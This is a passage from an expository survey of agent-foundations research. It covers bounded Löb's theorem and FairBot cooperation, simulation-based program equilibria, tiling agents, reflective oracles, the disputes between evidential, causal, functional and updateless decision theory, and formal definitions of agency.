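FairBot as defined so far may search for a proof forever. Critch's version, FairBot_k, looks only at proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) about a number k and a length limit f(k) that grows fast enough with k. If the system proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k), then it also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. Taking f(k) = k and p(k) as the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with itself shows that FairBot_k does cooperate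 with itself whenever k is large enough.

The theorem holds because the self-referential argument is the same for every k, except for the number k. Writing k takes only about log k digits, so the proofs grow much more slowly than the budget and eventually fit into it. How soon they fit depends mainly on the second step in the proof of Löb's theorem, where the system verifies that a proof exists. Critch thought it reasonable to expect that, in practical systems, the length of such a verification is at most a constant multiple of the length of the original proof.

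The published proof of the bounded theorem had a gap. Levine reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the gap while checking a list of open problems and proposed a repair, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine writes that the theorem requires "internal domination", which suggests that the problem lay in the condition on f. In Critch's 2016 preprint, the theorem requires only that f grow fast enough, but the proof also needs the system to be able to prove that f does so.

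An example shows the difference. Let p(k) say that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most k characters, and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If arithmetic is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough. Peano arithmetic can also prove that □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k), because either p(k) is true or the budget is 0, and no proof has 0 characters. The 2016 theorem would then let Peano arithmetic prove p(k) for all large k, and so prove its own consistency, which is impossible. FairBot_k avoids this problem because its budget is k.

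Researchers have since checked versions of the theorem by computer. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalised games between nine programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues then did this for a concrete extension of Peano arithmetic. They proved that the length of a verification grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is weaker than Critch expected but sufficient for the theorem. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, including about 96,000 for the bound.

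Nobody knows how large k must be, because Duclaux and colleagues proved only that a threshold exists. If verification were as demanding as their bound allows, the threshold could be far beyond the reach of any physical computer, because the 16th power of the number of binary digits in k stays larger than k until k passes about 10^32. Levine poses the general problem, still open, of how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ has a proof of k characters. Levine writes that an explicit polynomial bound would make it possible to calculate a k that is large enough.

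The work in Lean also settled some matches that had been hard to predict, including FairBot_k against CupodBot with the same budget, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had listed as an open problem in 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

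Critch, Dennis and Russell considered a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against everyone if its proof-search budget is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes the conditional true because its first half is false. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

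Other matches remain undecided because a program may need to prove that its opponent's search will fail, and that proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, suppose a program cooperates with itself if it finds a proof of at most k characters that it defects, and otherwise defects. If there were such a proof, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the program defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does. Among twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, 69 of the 78 pairings have a known outcome for large k. The other nine depend on the unsolved question of whether their proof system can prove, in about n characters, that none of its proofs of about that length reaches a contradiction.

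### Running the opponent instead

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the move it makes. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 programs. The last one cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.10, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

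In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterised what generalised versions of this program can achieve. Tennenholtz had proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Programs that use simulation can produce all of these outcomes if they share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than using Löb's theorem.

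*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers whether programs built on different principles can cooperate. FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program can. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either immediately or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the simulating program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

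### Trusting a successor

FairBot benefits from Löb's theorem because it needs to prove only one sentence about itself and its opponent. The same theorem is an obstacle to an agent trusting all of another agent's proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling agents", which build successors that follow the same pattern of decisions.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor can prove safe is safe. For each action, this guarantee has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that the action is safe and □φ is the statement that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, the agent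 can prove the guarantee only if it can prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent with a sound proof system therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same system, even though the successor is just as reliable.

A simple remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. One can build a tower of systems, starting with Peano arithmetic, in which each system can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* illustrates this with a gambling game. In each round, a program receives the program that would control the next round. It doubles down only if it can prove that the next program is safe, and otherwise takes the winnings. A program that uses level 7 of the tower accepts one that uses level 6, but not a copy of itself. Even if the level drops by only one each round, the program at level 0 accepts no successor of this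 kind, so the game ends after a fixed number of rounds.

Logicians can also construct an endless descending sequence of systems, each of which proves the next one sound, so the agents never run out of levels. But agents that trust their successors face a new difficulty, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point may prove that its successor will make sure this happens, and so not press it. If every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses the button.

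A more realistic agent would rely on probabilities and have limited time. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, described both extensions as open problems. Logical induction has since provided part of the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a logical inductor roughly trusts its own future probabilities: if it assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 80%, it already gives the sentence a probability of about 80% or more under that assumption. This does not contradict Löb's theorem because the trust is only approximate. The result covers only beliefs, so an agent still needs a rule for deciding when such a belief is strong enough to justify building a successor.

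### Agents that predict each other

Game theorists had encountered a similar circularity much earlier. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly and choose the best response, because the loser would have won by switching. In 1987 Ken Binmore used a diagonal argument like Turing's to show that no program can be a perfectly rational player that correctly predicts every program it might face.

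Learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some repeated games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately. Each player acts on its prediction, and the opponent may respond to that action by changing its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other and end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". The difficulty is finding a large class of policies that also includes the best responses to beliefs about that class. The class of all computable policies does not meet this requirement because, as with AIXI, planning with a universal prior over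 it is not computable.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle on its own. A reflective oracle receives a probability p and a program that outputs 0 or 1. It answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and "no" if the program outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle.

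The random answers prevent the usual contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that the answers to all questions can be consistent at once, using the kind of fixed-point theorem that shows that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players who ask the oracle about each other each choose heads half of the time, which is the game's equilibrium.

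Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in 2016 to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of policies contains all computable policies and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. In an unknown environment, an agent that plans with such a prior may still never learn to act well, for much the same reasons as AIXI. But if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. This does not conflict with Foster and Young's theorem, because the players in that theorem can have payoffs from a continuous range, most of which no program can compute. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the results and proved convergence in the sense of Kalai and Lehrer for known repeated games.

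No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but some are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its answer to each query until the answer settles on the right value, although no program can determine in general when the answer has settled.

### Which equilibrium

The agents with reflective oracles that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano defined always play a Nash equilibrium, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas two FairBots cooperate. An agent with an oracle picks its best action and treats the other player's choice as given, while FairBot's code fixes its choice. Decision theory studies which of these is the right way to reason about one's own action.

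Both approaches also do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach when there are several. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. One reflective oracle leads both to choose left, and another leads both to choose right. With a third, each player chooses at random and they match half the time. All three satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle, so the equilibrium depends on which oracle is used.

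Programs that use proofs have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot can turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but they offer no way to solve that problem. They can see how two transparent agents would agree to cooperate, but find it harder to see how three would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

One could choose among programs by letting them compete. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits one of eight programs, including FairBot_k. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, in others they always defect, and in one they both cooperate with a probability of 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended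 in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% did, so the result depends on which programs are available.

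## Counterfactuals in decisions

An agent takes only one action, but to choose it, the agent has to compare what would happen under each of several. A statement of what would happen if something were different from what it is, such as one's own action, is a counterfactual. Most decision theorists accept expected utility and disagree about the counterfactuals that go into it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared formula as

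EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. In evidential decision theory (EDT), this is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability the agent would assign to o on learning that it had done a. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would cause.

### Conditioning and intervening

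The two theories differ when an action is a sign of something that it does not cause. In 1980, the philosopher Brian Skyrms described an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer 1,000,000. Suppose also that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that half of all people have it.

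A smoker then has a 10.8% chance of avoiding cancer, and a non-smoker has an 89.2% chance. An EDT agent conditions on the action, assigns an expected value of 109,000 to smoking and 892,000 to refraining, and therefore refrains. This seems wrong, because refraining does not remove the lesion.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the causal alternative exact. In a causal graph, arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, here from the lesion to smoking and from the lesion to cancer. A rule for each variable gives its probabilities once the variables with arrows into it have values. The operation do(smoke) deletes the arrows into "smoking", sets that variable to "yes", and recalculates everything downstream of it. Everything else keeps its old probability. The two calculations differ in a single term:

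P(cancer | smoke) = Σ P(L | smoke) P(cancer | L)

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(L) P(cancer | L)

L stands for whether the agent has the lesion. Under the second formula, the chance of cancer is 50% whatever they do, so smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining is worth 500,000.

Philosophers often define CDT without graphs. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines the value of an act A as Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The lesion case has two such hypotheses, cancer either way and no cancer either way, and the values of the two acts are again 501,000 and 500,000.

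### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a harder case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

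| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability p that the box is full for either act, because the act cannot change what is in the box. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever the predictor did.

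People who take one box nevertheless leave much richer on average. Joyce and others reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each of those people would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They compare taking one box with refusing to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison fails. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing causes the predictor to fill that box, but would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing has no effect on a lesion.

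Some evidential decision theorists reject the usual verdicts. Ellery Eells argued that an agent can notice its own craving, which is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. An agent following this version of EDT smokes, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The choice depends heavily on what the agent knows about itself and how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) lists the conditions for a Newcomb problem, including some that people seldom state. One of these is that the participants come from some population, perhaps only people who have read a book on decision theory. A predictor that is 99% accurate across that population may not be 99% accurate for a member with unusual information about themselves.

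Choice can still arguably be defined exactly when the causal model is given. Joyce's formula and Pearl's graphs agree whenever they encode the same facts about what depends on what. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also cites theorems by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont, in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that represent preferences over interventions in causal models. The graph is an input, as the list of outcomes was for utility theory, but Pearl explained how to infer much of the graph from observation and experiment. There is still dispute over whether a rational agent should use these causal probabilities when somebody has predicted its choice.

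### The five-and-ten problem

An intervention sets the action from outside, as if it had no causes. This is awkward for a program that has access to its own code, because its action is a mathematical fact that it might prove. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill and whose goal is to get as much money as possible.

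If the agent is certain that it will take the 10, then taking the 5 has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that many theorists, starting with Andrei Kolmogorov, have defined conditional probabilities in such cases. But a definition can supply a number without ensuring that the number is sensible.

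An agent that relies on proofs has a worse problem. Suppose the agent is a program A, and the universe is a program U that outputs 5 if A outputs 5, and 10 if A outputs 10. A knows the code of both programs. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

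One would expect the search to fail. But let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The agent's proof system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that favours the 5, and outputs 5.
3. U therefore outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A does not output 10, so the second half of S is also true, because in logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false.
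5. So if S is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5. S is true and the agent has made no logical mistake, so more thinking would not help it. The statement "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" is true only because A does not output 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program from the previous section that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" goes wrong in the same way.

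### Attempts at repair

The agent above treats its two options differently, since it acts only on proofs that favour the 5. It could instead search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a value to both options. In this universe it would take the 10, because the honest proof is very short. But if a more complicated program with the same behaviour replaces U, the honest proof becomes longer, while the length of the spurious proof hardly changes.

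A better rule is for the agent to consider the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and take an action as soon as it finds a proof that the action leads to the payoff being considered. Suppose the agent proved "if I take the 5, I get 10". It would then take the 5 and get 5, making the sentence false, which cannot happen if its proof system proves only truths. Whenever the agent acts on a proof, it makes the "if" part of the proved sentence true, so a spurious proof cannot lead it to choose a bad action.

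A spurious proof can still lead an agent to reject a good action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice between action 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and an alternative that yields 5. Action 1 looks best, since Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent. Suppose an agent takes action 1 only if it proves that doing so yields 10. If it took action 1, Peano arithmetic could prove that it did, and therefore that the payoff is 10 and Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would yield 0. The agent can use this argument to prove "if I take action 1, I get 0", so it chooses the alternative and gets 5.

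The post used the example against Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs show what would really happen. Roughly, if it is much easier to prove that an action leads to one outcome than to another, the first outcome should be the real consequence. Here there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0 and, if arithmetic is consistent, no proof that it yields 10, yet we would expect it to yield 10.

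Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why the five-and-ten problem remains even if, as people often suggest, a real agent can't be certain of its own action because its hardware might fail. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Second, an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits may expect turning right to be a disaster, because it imagines the damage along with the turn.

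The agent could also force itself to try every action now and then, at times it cannot predict. This gives it evidence about the consequences of each action, but only when the action is taken unpredictably. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job explores in this way, and the interviewer can read its source code. She would reject an applicant that steals habitually, but may accept one that steals rarely and at random. The applicant then learns from its experiments that stealing is profitable, although she would not have hired it if its policy were to steal.

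*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent evaluate each action in an explicit counterfactual instead of inferring the action's value from having chosen it. This solves the five-and-ten problem. However, it amounts to intervening on the action, so the agent again takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing an output instead of an act

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a different approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Suppose a decision algorithm S returns Y on input X. Then every program that runs S, or an equivalent algorithm, on X also receives Y. Dai treated the physical universe as one such program. S should return the output with the best consequences across all the programs its preferences cover, including any in which a predictor simulates it.

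The algorithm also does not update on its input in the usual way. Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, she pays the agent 10,000 dollars, provided she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The agent starts with 100 dollars and sees heads. An agent that considers only the heads case refuses to pay. But if the prediction is always right, an algorithm that pays on heads ends up with either 0 or 10,100 dollars, an average of 5,050. One that refuses always ends up with 100. Since paying on heads costs 50 dollars on average, it is worthwhile if it makes a favourable prediction at least one percentage point more likely.

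Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A later version chooses a complete policy at once. As *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) states it, the agent finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

and then returns f(X). The sum runs over possible histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f.

Demski and Garrabrant show that ignoring what one has just seen can be sensible even without strange predictors. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who is good at reasoning about her. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, so she loses 1 dollar half of the time, or 50 cents on average.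 If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. A UDT agent therefore hides a low card. But it must have considered every possible situation in advance, which is impossible for an agent much smaller than its world.

Yudkowsky and Soares named their related theory functional decision theory (FDT). They kept Pearl's operator but moved the intervention. Let F be a variable for the output of the agent's decision function. FDT chooses

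argmax E(U | do(F = a))

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor uses an accurate model of the function. Setting F to "one box" gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full, and setting it to "both" gives it a 1% chance, so the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from F to the lesion, so an FDT agent smokes.

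The theories also differ about a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if they will pay her 1,000 dollars on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver would probably leave it in the desert.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | After reaching town |
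|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Refrain | Keep the money |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Keep the money |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | Pay |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended functional decision theory (FDT) in a philosophy journal with new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory. In one of them, the best action is worse than another whatever the causal facts are.

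### If a program gave a different output

An agent using FDT must work out what else would be different if F had another value. But a deterministic function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the function returns "one box", asking what would happen if it returned "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and counterpossibles about programs are often called logical counterfactuals.

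Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define this notion. They first write their theory with an operator that makes a logical sentence true, but say it is unclear how to define the operator. They then assume that somebody supplies a graph of the logical dependencies. Dai left the same task to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein stated the problem most sharply in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They asked which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm gave an output that it logically cannot give, and how that would affect other algorithms. They were not sure that the question was meaningful.

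The standard account of counterfactuals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, provides no answer. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is trivially true whatever B is. So "if the function returned 'both', the box would be full" and "if the function returned 'both', the box would be empty" both hold. Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds, all of them less similar to ours than any possible one. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) objects that earlier work of this kind doesn't explain enough about how the impossible worlds differ from one another, and divides worlds into those where logic works normally and "anti-logical" ones. This division is not specific enough for an agent, which would have to know whether the predictor's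 program changes along with its own in the most similar impossible world.

An agent using logical induction could condition on "my program outputs 5" while this is still uncertain. But once the probability of that sentence approaches zero, the logical induction criterion hardly constrains what the agent should expect if the sentence were true. This is again the problem that conditioning on an event of probability zero gives 0/0.

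Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, listed several difficulties with supposing that an agent's function returns something other than what it does. Mathematicians do suppose false things in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent instead stays certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition, its probabilities break the laws of probability, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, such as whether the function would still give the same answers in other problems.

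Yudkowsky and Soares noted that mathematicians comfortably reason about the consequences of unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. People can therefore reason from an impossible supposition when they don't know it is impossible, but this doesn't explain how an agent should do so when it can calculate its own output, as in the five-and-ten problem.

### Bomb and other objections

Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill also reject FDT's verdicts. MacAskill's 2019 *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a choice between two open boxes. Taking Right costs 100 dollars. Left contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if she expected it to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent learns from a note that she predicted Right. An FDT agent takes Left,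 because if its function returned "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the agent can see the bomb. He holds that an agent that knows for certain what each option leads to should take the better one.

Abram Demski replied that we should judge a policy by its expected utility before the prediction. A policy of taking Left leads to death once in 10^24 cases, and a policy of taking Right costs 100 dollars almost every time. Left is then better unless the agent would pay more than 10^26 dollars to avoid death. MacAskill considers this standard wrong too. He argues that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches, but who has since learned that they prefer hummus, should not order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy under the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This resolves the sandwich case, but it doesn't answer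 the objection that only the present options matter once the agent sees the bomb. Another reader pointed out that the verdict depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty box, only the agent's response to an empty box affects the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right when there is a bomb.

Schwarz gives a case in which following FDT seems to make people's lives worse. Someone is sure that having children would make them miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. They believe their father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against children, they would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. One reader replied that the story is contradictory if every generation must make the same choice. Schwarz responded that he had assumed only a reliable connection between the generations' choices, which permits exceptions.

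The verdicts also depend on how a predictor works. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She does not run anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat her like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. Somewhere in a series of cases between a lesion and a full simulation, a tiny physical change would reverse the recommendation. Whether two systems run the same algorithm may itself be a matter of interpretation. Suppose two calculators are identical except that one displays a minus sign wherever the other does not. They compute different functions if the sign means "negative" on both, but the same function if its meaning is reversed on the second. For these reasons, MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone defines its counterfactuals.

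Supporters often answer such cases by saying that FDT agents end up with more. Both critics point out that this depends on the environment, since someone could reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, makes the same objection, and a reader replied that one can construct such an environment against any theory. Supporters therefore restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which only the agent's behaviour affects the outcome, but they haven't agreed on how to define fairness. A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

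### Avoiding impossible suppositions

Some researchers try to get the same choices from suppositions that could be true. Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", since such agents are possible. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) separates what the agent expects from what an accurate model would predict. It also adds a variable D, representing the agent's decision theory, to a system of structural equations, the equations behind Pearl's graphs. Asking what would happen if D were different is then an ordinary causal question. The answer helps a designer choose which decision theory to install, but an agent that already has a program and knows its output still has to compare its options.

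*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) keeps CDT and changes what the agent believes about where it is. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to receive $1,000,000 more. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. A causal decision theorist who cares about the real agent's money therefore takes one box.

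Many of the paper's results assume that the predictor's response changes continuously with the agent's probability of each action. If the response can change abruptly, there is a decision problem whose best policy CDT cannot justify under any theory of such beliefs that satisfies two mild conditions: the agent must consider it possible that it is an exact copy whenever such a copy might exist, and must not believe it could be in a situation that never occurs.

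The best policy can be defined exactly for a large class of problems, those with a single player and a complete tree of possible events, including how any predictor responds to each policy. One calculates the expected utility of every policy and chooses the highest. Demski defends UDT on this ground, and has described FDT as a deliberately vague umbrella term for theories of this kind. Whoever writes the tree settles the difficult counterfactuals in advance by deciding how the predictor responds. In the five-and-ten problem, we can easily compare agents from outside by replacing one with another and running the universe again. Nobody has defined how an agent can make the same comparison using its own source code, so for such an agent there is not yet a candidate definition to apply the four tests to.

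## Agents, goals and how to tell that a system has them

Decision theories specify what an agent should choose, but not which systems are agents. Levine places three examples on a scale: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess program plans many moves ahead to reach checkmate, and a person chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. A definition of agency should explain what increases along this scale, and it should exclude a stone. Requiring that some utility function fit the system's behaviour is not enough, because one can be found for any system, including the stone.

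### The shorter description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished different ways of explaining a system's behavior. In the physical stance, we predict the behavior from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as if it were a rational agent whose beliefs and desires determine its actions. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

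Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three kinds of system that Dennett considered. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better explanation. A program that plays Go with a large neural network is better described by its goal, because its mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

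Orseau and colleagues made this comparison exact for a system that receives a sequence of inputs x and returns a sequence of outputs y. A device is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next output directly from the history. An agent has a utility function and a model of its environment. At each step it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. M_d(y | x) is the probability that a weighted mixture of devices gives to the observed outputs, and M_g(y | x) is the corresponding probability for a mixture of agents. If both kinds of system are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

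P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

They tested the formula on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on the previous move and what is directly in front of them, while the agents try to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. When it took 66 steps to reach another balloon only 36 steps away, the factor was still nearly 100,000, because that balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the devices as under the agents.

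### Adapting to different effects

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but only by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method could classify such a rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that if a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that citing a goal can hardly shorten the description.

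In their own definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues start from a causal graph and give every variable V a second variable Ṽ, its mechanism, which determines how V depends on the variables with arrows into it. An experimenter can change the mechanisms too. V is a decision, and W is something the decision aims at, if

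1. Ṽ responds to changes in W̃ even when W no longer affects any other variable, and
2. Ṽ stops responding to changes in W̃ when V no longer affects any other variable.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.7 by choosing to step right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in most trials and the mouse has time to learn this, it steps left. It also steps left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time. But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would ignore changes in the ice. The mouse therefore treats its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

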